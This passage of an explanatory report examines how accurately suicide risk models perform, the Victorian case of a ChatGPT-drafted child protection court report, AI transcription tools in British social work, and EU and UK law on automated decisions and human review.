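Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from 42 studies of young people, with a pooled sensitivity of 80 per cent for suicide attempts. Only five of those studies tested a model on patients outside the original data. Nine were cross-sectional, meaning they measured the risk factors and the outcome at the same time, so they could not show that a model predicts future outcomes.

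### From a likelihood ratio to a person's risk

The positive likelihood ratio is the share of true cases that a model flags divided by the share of everyone else that it flags:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, the ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.05, or 10. Spittal and colleagues describe 10 as the minimum for a clinically meaningful test, and the models they pooled came close to it. To find out what a flag means for one person, the calculation has three steps:

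1. Turn the base rate into odds by dividing it by one minus itself. A base rate of 2 per cent becomes 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 0.0204.
2. Multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio. Here that gives 0.204.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus themselves. This gives 0.204 ÷ 1.204, or about 17 per cent.

Spittal and colleagues applied a ratio of 10 to groups with very different base rates:

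| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Odds before the flag | Odds after the flag | Risk if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 0.0204 | 0.204 | 17% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 0.190 | 1.90 | 66% |

The same model would be correct for one in every 1,000 people it flagged in the general population, and for 66 per cent of those it flagged among people with a recent episode of self-harm. But the 66 per cent figure is for another episode of self-harm, not for death, and it covers a whole year, whereas a hospital deciding whether someone can go home is more concerned with the next few days or weeks. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, 6.5 per cent of patients self-harm within a year but only 2.1 per cent within four weeks. Even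 a model with a ratio of 20, twice that of the pooled models, would be correct for only about 30 per cent of the patients it flagged for those four weeks.

Some of the paper's other figures appear to be wrong. It reports that 90 to 96 per cent of people whom the models did not flag for self-harm did not harm themselves. But with a base rate of 2.1 per cent, a rule that flagged nobody would be right 97.9 per cent of the time, and any useful model must do better. This does not affect the positive predictive values, which agree with the calculation above.

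### The five models that passed

A month later, researchers at Oxford published a review that seems to contradict this. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, examined 167 models and found five that performed well in external validation, or testing on patients who were not in the data used to build the model. They wrote that blanket criticism of the models' predictions is "not evidence-based".

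To count as good, a model needed both good discrimination and good calibration. Discrimination is how accurately the model ranks people by risk, which the AUC measures. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 people a 2 per cent risk, about 20 of them should have the outcome. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a model that reported double each person's true risk would rank people perfectly but cause unnecessary alarm.

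One of the five models, OxMIS, estimates the one-year risk of suicide for people with severe mental illness. The other four, by Gregory Simon and colleagues in the United States, estimate the risk of a suicide attempt or death in the 90 days after a medical or mental health visit. OxMIS was well calibrated in two separate tests, although it overestimated the risk for the few patients it placed above 5 per cent. Simon's models for suicide deaths overestimated the risk by a factor of two to four for the 0.5 per cent of patients with the highest predicted risk. These patients are the most likely to be offered intensive help, so a service should not quote the predicted percentage to them without checking locally that it is accurate.

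Spittal and colleagues also review Simon's work, which helps to explain the disagreement. In their table, his model for suicide after a mental health visit has a sensitivity of 48 per cent and a specificity of 96 per cent. But only 0.3 per cent of its flags were followed by a suicide within 90 days. A model's estimate that someone's risk is 0.3 per cent, about ten times the average, can be correct even though nearly everyone it flags survives. It is therefore reasonable both for the Oxford researchers to call this good prediction and for Spittal and colleagues to call it too inaccurate for deciding who gets treatment.

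The reviewers agree that most of the research is poor. The Oxford group rated every study that developed a model as at high risk of bias. Researchers had tested only 8 per cent of the models on new patients, and 26 of the 29 tests used American data. Models do not always work well in new settings. In one study that Spittal and colleagues include, a model used in an American Indian health service had a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, so a flag there barely changed a patient's estimated risk.

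They do disagree about policy. Spittal and colleagues see no reason to change the guidelines, but Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that NICE never had the evidence for such firm rules. Its review of risk assessment included only two studies. Both compared ratings by different kinds of clinician and found no difference in accuracy, and neither tested whether using a tool helps or harms patients. The committee relied mainly on its own experience, yet saw no need to recommend more research. NHS England then extended the rules to other patients without a new review of the evidence.

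These criticisms are fair, but a lack of evidence that the tools cause harm does not show that they help. Seyedsalehi and Fazel themselves want the models' effect on patients tested before services adopt them. People on both sides have an interest in the outcome. Seena Fazel helped to develop OxMIS, while two of Spittal's co-authors, Nav Kapur and Keith Hawton, did much of the research behind the NHS England guidance.

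### REACH VET: a score that prompts a call

The largest programme to use such a model, REACH VET, uses it to offer people more care. The US Veterans Health Administration launched the programme nationwide in 2017. According to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, the model estimates every patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days and flags the top 0.1 per cent, about 6,800 people a month in 2021. A coordinator at each site tells the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient to offer more support, such as a safety plan, more frequent contact or help getting to appointments.

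The model identifies patients at higher risk of suicide but seems very poor at predicting deaths. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* found that 0.05 per cent of its flags preceded a suicide and that it missed 98.1 per cent of the deaths. It could hardly avoid missing most deaths because it flags only one patient in a thousand. Those patients accounted for 1.9 per cent of the suicides, so they were about 19 times as likely to die by suicide as the average patient.

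To find out whether the programme helped, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, used the records of 173,313 patients. A simple comparison of patients before and after the flag would mislead, because the model picks people at their worst and many would improve anyway. The researchers dealt with this in three steps, shown here for the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt:

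1. Among flagged patients, the share fell by 10 percentage points between the six months before the flag and the six months after. Among patients with scores just below the cut-off, it fell by 4 points. The difference was 6 points.
2. They ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. The same comparison gave falls of 7 and 3 points, a difference of 4.
3. They attributed the remaining 2 points to the programme.

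McCarthy and colleagues put the fall at 5 points after adjusting for age and sex. The adjustment changed the estimate surprisingly much given how little the groups differed in either, so the smaller figure is a safer guide. Flagged patients also missed fewer appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan.

The programme had no measurable effect on deaths. About 28 of every 10,000 flagged patients died by suicide within six months, and the estimated effect ranged from 6 fewer deaths per 10,000 to 19 more. The study was therefore too small to show whether the programme saves lives. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) returned to the question in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* because the earlier analysis of deaths followed patients for such a short time.

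The finding on suicide attempts is also uncertain. The groups were already on slightly different trends before the flag, and most of the researchers worked for the department that runs the programme. Clinicians busy with flagged patients might also have given less attention to those just below the cut-off, which would make the programme look better than it was.

The department has since introduced a new model, REACH VET 2.0, which no longer uses race or ethnicity and takes account of military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. The 2021 results apply only to the old model. The new model could flag different patients, but the benefit would still depend on what clinicians do when they call. By the end of 2018, clinicians were trying to contact 86 per cent of flagged patients and reaching about seven in ten of those they tried.

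### An alert on the doctor's screen

Colin Walsh and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tested a more limited use of automation in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025). Their model checked the records of patients arriving at three neurology clinics, where doctors do not routinely ask about suicide. If it flagged a patient, the doctor received one of two alerts, chosen at random. One interrupted the doctor's work and suggested asking the patient about suicide. The other appeared in a side panel in the patient's record.

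Doctors decided to screen the patient in 42 per cent of the 289 visits with the interrupting alert, but in only 4 per cent of the 307 visits with the side panel. A score that nobody has to look at may therefore change little, as in Douglas County. Even with the interrupting alert, doctors chose not to screen the patient in most visits. Some may have had good reasons, and others may have been short of time.

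The trial compared two alerts, with no group that had no alert, and was too small to show whether either prevented suicide attempts. Seyedsalehi and Fazel describe a larger trial that was under way in three American health systems in early 2026. Clinics in that trial start using a suicide risk model at different times, in random order, and rates of suicide attempts are compared with those under usual care. NICE had looked for this kind of study and found none.

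The Oxford review found that an earlier model by Walsh gave badly wrong risk percentages when other researchers tested it, although adjusting it to local data helped. Such errors matter less when an alert only prompts a doctor to ask a question, because the doctor does not need to know whether the risk is 1 or 3 per cent, only that the patient is worth asking. A hospital that used the percentage to decide whether to admit someone would need it to be accurate.

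### Language models

Most of these models use diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits, so they cannot consider what a patient said this morning. Language models can take this into account, which removes one of the main objections to risk scores. Most tests of how well language models judge suicide risk have compared their judgements with clinicians' opinions.

In August 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND, published *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. They wrote 30 questions about suicide that someone might ask a chatbot, and 13 clinicians rated how risky each would be to answer. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to the very low-risk questions and never to the very high-risk ones. The chatbots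 did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk.

Mental health services most need help with intermediate-risk cases, because staff can usually recognise very high and very low risk themselves. But the test used single questions rather than patients, and the clinicians' ratings may also have been wrong. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones McBain and his colleagues tested, so current systems may not make the same errors.

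Two of the studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled come closer to testing predictions about patients. In a Spanish study from 2025, the language model Guardian-BERT analysed the notes of 778 psychiatric patients, 18 per cent of whom had received treatment for self-harm. It flagged 91 per cent of those patients and 3 per cent of the others, so 87 per cent of its flags were right. However, this was a case-control study. If the model had the same error rates in a group where 2.1 per cent of patients self-harm, only about 40 per cent of its flags would be right.

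The other study tested TransformEHR, which uses the same type of neural network as ChatGPT but learns from health records. The study covered 126,800 stays or patients in veterans' psychiatric wards, and the model predicted suicide within 180 days. Its sensitivity was 45 per cent and its specificity was 96 per cent, close to the average for older methods. Because suicide is rare, only 1.6 per cent of the model's flags were correct, despite the more advanced software.

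To test a current language model fairly, researchers would give it and a group of clinicians the same interviews, record both sets of ratings, then follow the patients and count how many people each had missed and how many each had wrongly flagged. Spittal and colleagues suggest a different use, helping clinicians spot problems that treatment could change, such as heavy drinking or insomnia. This may be easier to get right because these problems are far more common than suicide, so a much larger share of the flags would be correct. They add that the software would have to do better than asking the patient.

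### Adding help, withholding it and detaining people

A score that is good enough for one purpose can be dangerous when used for another. The table applies the pooled accuracy figures to 1,000 people treated in hospital for self-harm, using the base rates from Spittal and colleagues.

| Within a year | Repeat self-harm | Suicide |
|---|---|---|
| People it happens to | 160 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 74 | 9 |
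| Wrongly flagged | 42 | 49 |
| Missed | 86 | 11 |

If the hospital gives everyone a proper assessment and also phones the people flagged for suicide risk, it makes 58 extra calls. Nine of them go to people who would otherwise die that year. The other 49 people get a call they may not have needed, which takes little effort and might help them anyway. The score doesn't reduce anyone's care.

If the hospital discharges everyone else without an assessment, it sends home 11 of the 20 people who will die and 86 of the 160 who will self-harm again. Nearly one in ten of the people it rated low risk will return to hospital within a year. NICE was most concerned about this use, and the accuracy figures support its rule.

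Detaining people because of the score would be worse. Of the 58 people flagged for suicide, 49 would lose their liberty although they were not going to die by suicide that year. The score could not show that the other nine were in immediate danger, which is usually what matters when a clinician considers keeping someone in hospital. NHS England warns that fear of admission often stops people from disclosing suicidal feelings. If patients learned that their answers could lead to detention, they would have a reason to hide those feelings, and any score based on their answers would become less accurate.

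The distinction between using scores to add help and using them to withhold it is harder to maintain when help is scarce. If a service gives 50 places in a therapy group to the people with the highest scores, it adds help for them and withholds it from everyone else. Spittal and colleagues object to this because most of the people who will self-harm are below the cut-off. That is a strong argument for offering therapy to everyone. If the service cannot afford to, it still has to choose, and a waiting list or a clinician's impression would also leave people out.

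Some evidence suggests that targeting could be worth the money. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation in which follow-up calls were cost-effective if the model had a specificity of 95 per cent and a sensitivity of at least 17 per cent. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the required sensitivity was 36 per cent. The pooled models meet both thresholds. But a simulation cannot show whether the people who miss out come to harm, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel point out that nobody has tested whether tools lead services to refuse care more often than clinicians already do.

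A service could test whether its risk score is reducing anyone's care by first setting a minimum that everyone gets whatever their score, such as an assessment, a safety plan and a follow-up appointment. It would use the score only to decide who gets something extra. It would then check whether people with low scores were waiting longer or getting fewer appointments than before. If they were, the service would be using the score to withhold care, even if no rule said so.

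In the invented case, the father has been talking about killing himself. If he had never used mental health services, a model based on health records would have little data on him and might well give him a low score. If an English crisis team used the score only to add help, someone would still talk to him and might learn about the separation and the night he came back to the flat. If the team used it to close referrals, no one would contact him, and the worker supporting the mother would lose a chance to learn that he was becoming more dangerous to her.

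## Generative AI in child protection reports and case notes

Staff can easily recognise a risk score as a computer's output and decide how far to trust it, but text from generative AI looks like any other text in a case file. A practitioner who uses ChatGPT only to write up an assessment may therefore change the assessment without noticing. This happened in Victoria in 2023, in a report to a court that was deciding whether a child needed protection.

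### The doll in the court report

The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) oversees how the state's public bodies handle personal information. Its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, published in September 2024, concerns a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. Child protection staff judged the child to be at unacceptable risk, and the Children's Court ordered the child's removal from the parents while the case continued. A worker then had to write a Protection Application Report, which covers the family's history and strengths, assesses the risks and recommends what the court should do.

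The worker drafted the report with ChatGPT in about September 2023. It stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll among the parents' strengths, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided to help the child develop. It also described sexually violent behaviour as "alleged misconduct" and credited the parents with care and support.

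OVIC blames the technology, explaining that language models predict likely words and do not reason or understand context. That explanation fits current models badly, and a model given the whole file would probably recognize why the doll mattered. But only the worker knows what they entered into ChatGPT. The department's logs show visits to the website, not what staff typed or what ChatGPT produced. The worker mentioned using ChatGPT to turn dot points into full paragraphs. If the dot points about the parents' strengths included "toys" and nothing about the father, even a much better model might have written the same sentence.

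The worker denied entering personal information and claimed to have checked and edited the results. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names. Colleagues had seen the worker type clients' names into ChatGPT while demonstrating it, and someone trying to save time would be unlikely to remove every name and put it back afterwards. The worker resigned, which limited what the department could find out.

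### Why the manager's signature did not help

The team manager reviewed and signed the report, which then went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department read it, noticed the odd language and inadequate risk assessment, and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one and told the people affected. In December 2023 it reported the incident to OVIC.

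The errors did not change any decision by child protection or the court. The child was already living away from the parents, and the department replaced the report. In another case, a similar error could have done much more damage. The department accepted that a report that understates the risk could lead child protection to do too little.

OVIC does not explain how the manager missed the passage. The manager could have found the contradiction by reading the report alone, without checking other records. The manager may have already agreed that the child needed protection and seen no reason to question every sentence in support of it. The manager may also have known the family mainly through the report, whereas the Allegheny screeners who caught wrong scores had read the records themselves. The lawyer had a hearing that day and may have been looking for anything the other side could attack.

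The team's habits probably mattered too. Colleagues had known for three or four months that the worker used ChatGPT, and the department had no rule about it. In May 2023 it had held sessions for managers and leaders on the risks of generative AI, expecting them to pass the message on. Senior staff also had wider concerns about how thorough the unit's risk assessments were, and a manager used to thin assessments might not have found this one unusual.

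### How far the use had spread

The worker admitted using ChatGPT for case notes, letters to clients and two court reports. Senior child protection staff then reviewed all 796 cases the unit had handled over a year and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use in court reports, case notes, case plans or risk assessments. They judged that none of these had the same potential to affect a risk assessment as the report about the doll. OVIC agreed after looking at nine examples.

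The figure of 100 is rough. The signs of ChatGPT use included American spelling, sophisticated vocabulary and overly positive descriptions, all of which a person can produce unaided. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice. They could also have missed ChatGPT text that a worker had edited well.

One of the examples describes a family home with unwashed dishes, empty pizza boxes, overflowing "trash cans" and mildew on the bathroom walls. The worker may have seen all of this, or may have typed "house very untidy" and let ChatGPT add the details. A reader of the file cannot tell which, and a court might treat the mildew as something a witness observed.

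The department also found that nearly 900 employees, about 13 per cent of its workforce of 7,000, had opened the ChatGPT website on its devices between July and December 2023. The figure does not show how many used it for casework. When the chief information officer emailed them all to ask what they had used it for, only ten replied, mentioning tasks such as translation, essays and a macro for Outlook.

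In its formal response, the department called the court report an isolated incident and argued that OVIC had not found staff using generative AI for sensitive work. OVIC replied that a report to the Children's Court in a child protection case was sensitive work. The worker's admissions also make it hard to defend the claim that the incident was isolated.

### The breaches and the ban

OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two of Victoria's Information Privacy Principles. Principle 3.1 requires reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, complete and up to date. Principle 4.1 requires reasonable steps to protect it from misuse, loss and unauthorised access, modification or disclosure. Entering the family's details into ChatGPT had disclosed them to OpenAI, the American company that runs it. The department cited its general technology policy, online privacy training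 and code of conduct. OVIC thought the department could not expect staff to work out from these how to use a new kind of tool.

The department issued specific guidance in October 2023, after the worker had drafted the report. It told staff not to enter client information into public tools or use them for child protection queries. OVIC considered the content broadly adequate but did not think guidance alone could control the risk, since the department could not see what staff were doing. Its compliance notice therefore required six actions:

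1. Direct child protection staff by 24 September 2024 not to use ChatGPT or similar web-based text tools in their work, including tools that connect to an outside provider through its programming interface.
2. Block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grammarly, from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026.
3. Scan regularly for similar new tools over the same two years, so that the department could block those as well.
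4. Prevent staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside an organisation's own documents and email, over the same period.
5. Notify OVIC as it carried out each of the first four actions.
6. Report to OVIC on how well they were working every March and September in 2025 and 2026.

The department could apply to have the second, third or fourth action lifted early if it had strong evidence of better controls. In October 2024 a speaker in the Parliament of Victoria (2024) relayed the department's assurance that it was meeting OVIC's requirements.

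The blocks are no longer compulsory. Neither OVIC nor the department appears to have announced a renewal or replacement, though the department may have chosen to keep the blocks in place. The direction to staff has no end date, so they are still formally barred from using public chatbots. The clearest gap is Microsoft 365 Copilot, because the notice covered it in a separate action that has expired.

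General rules for the Victorian public sector still apply. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) tells organisations to keep personal information out of free chatbots and not to use them for assessments or decisions that may affect people. In its invented example, an employee has a chatbot write a parole report, including the risk evaluation. A supervisor spots the flawed reasoning and rewrites the report, whereas the manager in the real case signed it.

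The rules are looser for tools that an organisation buys and runs in its own secure systems. OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) asks for a privacy assessment of each use and warns that some high-risk units may not be suited to the tools at all. It does not name child protection, but it treats summarising facts or evidence as a possible step in making a decision, which therefore needs the same care.

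### Transcription tools in British social work

British councils were buying these tools while Victoria was blocking them. The tools record and transcribe a conversation, then turn the transcript into a case note, a summary or a list of actions. According to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 85 local authorities were using them in social care.

That figure comes from a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. As CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, explains, the researchers worked with 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. They carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings at a February 2026 webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

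Most interviewees saved time. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes now and then. Several said they could listen better without a laptop in front of them, and some were finishing work on time for the first time in years.

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, in south-west Scotland, spoke at the same webinar. Before the council bought a tool called Magic Notes, its children's social workers were working nine hours a week more than their paid hours, and administration took up a third of their time. In a pilot with the adult protection team, staff saved "up to nine hours a week on average". It is unclear whether nine hours was the average or the maximum. The maximum seems more likely, because if administration takes up a third of a 45-hour week, saving nine hours would remove more than half of it. The council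 has since trained 1,100 staff, about 300 of whom use the tool regularly, and plans to repeat its original study of working time after a full year.

The tools also made mistakes. One social worker found suicidal thoughts described in a draft, although nobody had mentioned any in the conversation. The worker removed the passage before it reached the council's system. If it had stayed, a mental health team reading the record might have treated the person as a suicide risk. Other drafts contained the wrong names, or mentioned the weather and the family's pets when the important point was that the parents' arguments were distressing their child. One worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

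Nobody knows how common such errors are. Most councils that evaluated the tools measured time saved, and few had the money to study the quality of records or the effect on families. Academic research suggests the tools transcribe people with some accents and speech impediments less accurately, so errors may be more common for some people than for others.

Recording can also change what people say. Some children disliked having a recording device in the room because it reminded them of police interviews. Social workers in adult services said they would not use one with someone who had paranoia or schizophrenia. If a mother leaves out a strangulation because the conversation is being recorded, the assessment will be wrong even if the transcript is accurate.

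### Who checks the drafts

In the councils the institute studied, social workers were responsible for checking and correcting each draft. Some went through it line by line and saved no time. Others spent about two minutes looking for obvious errors and then pasted the draft into the council's system.

The time a tool saves depends partly on how long workers spend checking its drafts. If a visit takes an hour to write up by hand and the software produces a draft almost instantly, a worker who checks the draft for two minutes saves 58 minutes, while one who checks it for 40 minutes saves 20. A council that judges the tool by hours saved will rate the first worker's use of it as more successful.

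None of the interviewees thought errors were getting into their own records, but some saw apparent AI errors in their colleagues' records, so at least some workers are probably overconfident. Morgan's council requires staff to edit every note and asks first-line managers to do extra quality checks, partly so that records do not look as though AI wrote them. Looking human-written is a poor test of accuracy, because a polished and personal note can still be false, and it would lack the strange wording that revealed the use of AI in the Victorian report.

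Members of the public also want someone to check AI notes. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) showed carers in England different versions of an imaginary care assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, AI took the notes and a social worker checked the summary. In a third, AI took the notes and no check was mentioned. Jed Meers told the webinar that ratings fell sharply in the third version. With a check, AI notes scored higher than handwritten ones for openness and for collecting enough information to make a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. The carers were told that a check took place but not how long it lasted, so their ratings apply equally to a careful check and a two-minute skim.

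### What the profession tells social workers

Social workers are responsible for their records even when another person or an AI tool drafts them. Morgan bases his council's editing rule on the code of the Scottish Social Services Council, which regulates social workers in Scotland and requires accurate and transparent records. A general duty like this does not specify how carefully to check a draft or which documents a tool may draft.

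Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) summarises the institute's finding that social workers are held responsible for their use of AI tools despite a lack of training and guidance. Some councils in the study banned the tools from statutory work (the assessments and meetings required by law), while others used them wherever they could. Some police forces banned the tools from joint meetings with social workers and children because they doubted their accuracy. Health services have their own rules about which transcription products staff may use. A social worker meeting with a police officer and a nurse may therefore have to follow three policies at once.

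The institute wants regulators and local authorities to write common guidance for statutory work. It also suggests that councils list the tools in a public register, though this would help a court or a family only a little unless each record also showed which parts AI had drafted. Bruff asked how much weight a court should give such a record compared with one a person wrote, and who should be accountable if an AI error leads to a wrong decision. Neither question is settled, and in the meantime social workers have the duty to check the record.

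### What an error does in each task

Morgan describes Magic Notes as a Dictaphone and a typist in one, and says his council does not ask it to analyse anything. This is fair for a transcript, but when the tool produces a summary, it also selects what to leave out, which a typist does not do. The table uses the nurse's case to compare five tasks that people often group as paperwork.

| Task | Possible error | Effect on the assessment | How to catch it |
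|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | "He did choke me" becomes "he didn't choke me" | Reverses a fact | Listen to the recording, if the service has kept it |
| Summary | The note mentions an argument but not the strangulation | Hides a fact from anyone who reads only the summary | Compare it with the transcript |
| Chronology | The assault appears before the separation instead of after it | Makes the danger look as if it has passed | Check each date against the original record |
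| Analysis | The father's return to the flat shows his commitment to his son | Gives a true fact the wrong meaning | Ask someone who knows the case |
| Recommendation | Close the case because the father has moved out | Can leave the family without help | Decide independently before reading it |

The tasks lower in the table involve more judgement, and a checker has less to compare them with, but the tasks at the top also carry risk. A later worker may never return to the recording, so a misheard word can pass through the summary and the chronology into the analysis. A bad summary can even be harder to spot than a bad analysis, because it may omit the facts a reader would need to notice the error. The Victorian report included what the father had done with the doll, so readers could disagree with the later passage.

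OVIC's guidance on enterprise tools gives a hypothetical example. A woman sends a regulator a 20-page complaint about a government department and asks for $20,000 in compensation. An officer reads the complaint once, uses AI to reduce it to two pages, and sends the department only the summary. The summary understates the harm she suffered, which the officer doesn't notice despite having read the original, and the department offers her $1,000.

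### Writing the analysis

The main argument for keeping AI out of the analysis is that practitioners work out what they think by writing it down. To explain why a risk is serious, a worker has to choose the facts that matter, deal with those that conflict and say how one leads to another. Someone editing an AI-generated draft can skip this work because the sentences already connect. The Victorian department's guidance to staff similarly states that generative AI "should not replace your own research, analysis and content development".

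The passage about the doll is the best evidence for the argument. OVIC thought it so inappropriate that no human practitioner could reasonably have written it. Yet a practitioner read it, said they had checked it, and left it in. This suggests that people accept judgements in a draft that they would never have made themselves. It is only one case, though, and the worker may have been careless before using ChatGPT. Writing without AI does not guarantee thought either. Reviewers of the unit's files often could not tell ChatGPT's text from the results of poor practice.

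Supporters of the tools reply that social workers already spend too long writing and too little time with families. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, accepts that transcription could give them considerably more time with the people in their care, provided that someone reviews the output properly. One social worker told the institute that she now had time to message children and ask about their day at school. If a child tells her something new in one of those conversations, it may improve her assessment more than another hour of writing would.

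So far the evidence for this comes mostly from workers' and managers' own reports. Time saved on notes does not automatically go to families. Morgan says his council is not using the tool to cut costs, but he knows of areas that saw the extra time as a chance to give social workers more cases. His planned study of working time could show whether staff in Dumfries and Galloway are spending more hours with children, but not whether their assessments have improved.

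The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because much of the reported saving comes from transcribing conversations and writing up meetings. A service can automate those tasks and still require the practitioner to write the analysis. It is harder to judge whether having AI draft the analysis too would save enough extra time to justify the risk. A trial could test this by giving social workers the same case file, with a detail like the doll planted in it. Half would write the analysis themselves, and half would edit an AI draft containing a misreading of that detail. Researchers would count how many in each group interpreted the detail correctly and measure how long they took.

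After the practitioner has written the analysis, AI could also compare it with the rest of the file and point out facts that are missing or are given two different meanings. Current models should be able to detect when a report describes the same doll as an object of abuse and as a sign of good parenting. They would raise some false alarms, and a worker might start relying on them to find every mistake. But the worker would have had to think about the doll before seeing the software's comments.

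## What the law requires of human review

The manager who signed the Victorian court report had reviewed it, but the passage about the doll still reached the court. A law that requires human review therefore has to specify what the reviewer must do, and few laws do so in much detail. Most of these laws also apply only to certain kinds of software or decisions, so an agency can sometimes avoid them by how it describes its tool.

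### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies and most public bodies handle personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.

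An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the automated result. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the facts behind it and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

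The court considered three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that software alone produced the score.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. Lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and a low one led them to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

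The score was therefore an automated decision in its own right, and unlawful unless an exception applied. If only the lender had been treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so organisations must comply even if nobody complains.

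A council that bought risk scores from a company and nearly always followed them would be in much the same position as the lender. The judgment is harder to apply to an agency that calculates its own scores, because it holds all the information and can explain it. A court would be more likely to ask whether the agency's staff had really made the decision.

The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". It took its account of lenders' behaviour from the German court that referred the case (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A case about risk scores could therefore depend on an agency's records of how often staff override them. Allegheny's supervisors, who override their tool fairly often, look much less bound by a score than Spanish police, who almost always keep the risk level VioGén assigns. The comparison is only an analogy, because police work against crime falls under a separate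 EU directive with its own restriction on automated decisions.

Article 22 is stricter about sensitive data, including health records. An agency may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs safeguards in either case. A mental health service would have to meet these conditions before letting a suicide risk model close referrals by itself. An explanatory passage in the GDPR also says that solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child.

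Regulators enforce these rules. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. Uber had used automated systems to deactivate accounts without adequately informing the drivers, Reuters reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). The company plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews.

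### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22. The new rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions without human involvement if they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Critics of the change argued in a submission to the UK Parliament that a human in the loop was "not a panacea" but was working as a safety net.

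The old restriction still applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data. For these, an organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that makes the decision necessary or permits it. Most files on child protection, domestic abuse or mental health contain health information, so the reform loosens the rules much less for these services than for a lender.

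The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful". Ministers can define it through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, and could specify whether a supervisor's quick approval counts.

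The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. It plans to follow this with a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance in this area as "forthcoming".

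The draft covers simple tools as well as AI. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. If the hospital uses those categories to decide who is seen first, without meaningful human involvement, it is making automated decisions. The regulator's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* explains that a decision that would matter little to most people can be significant for someone at risk, such as a child. Closing the nurse's report could be significant for that reason. The draft says an AI summary of a meeting usually falls outside the rules because it seldom has significant effects, but a summary that left out the strangulation could have very significant ones.

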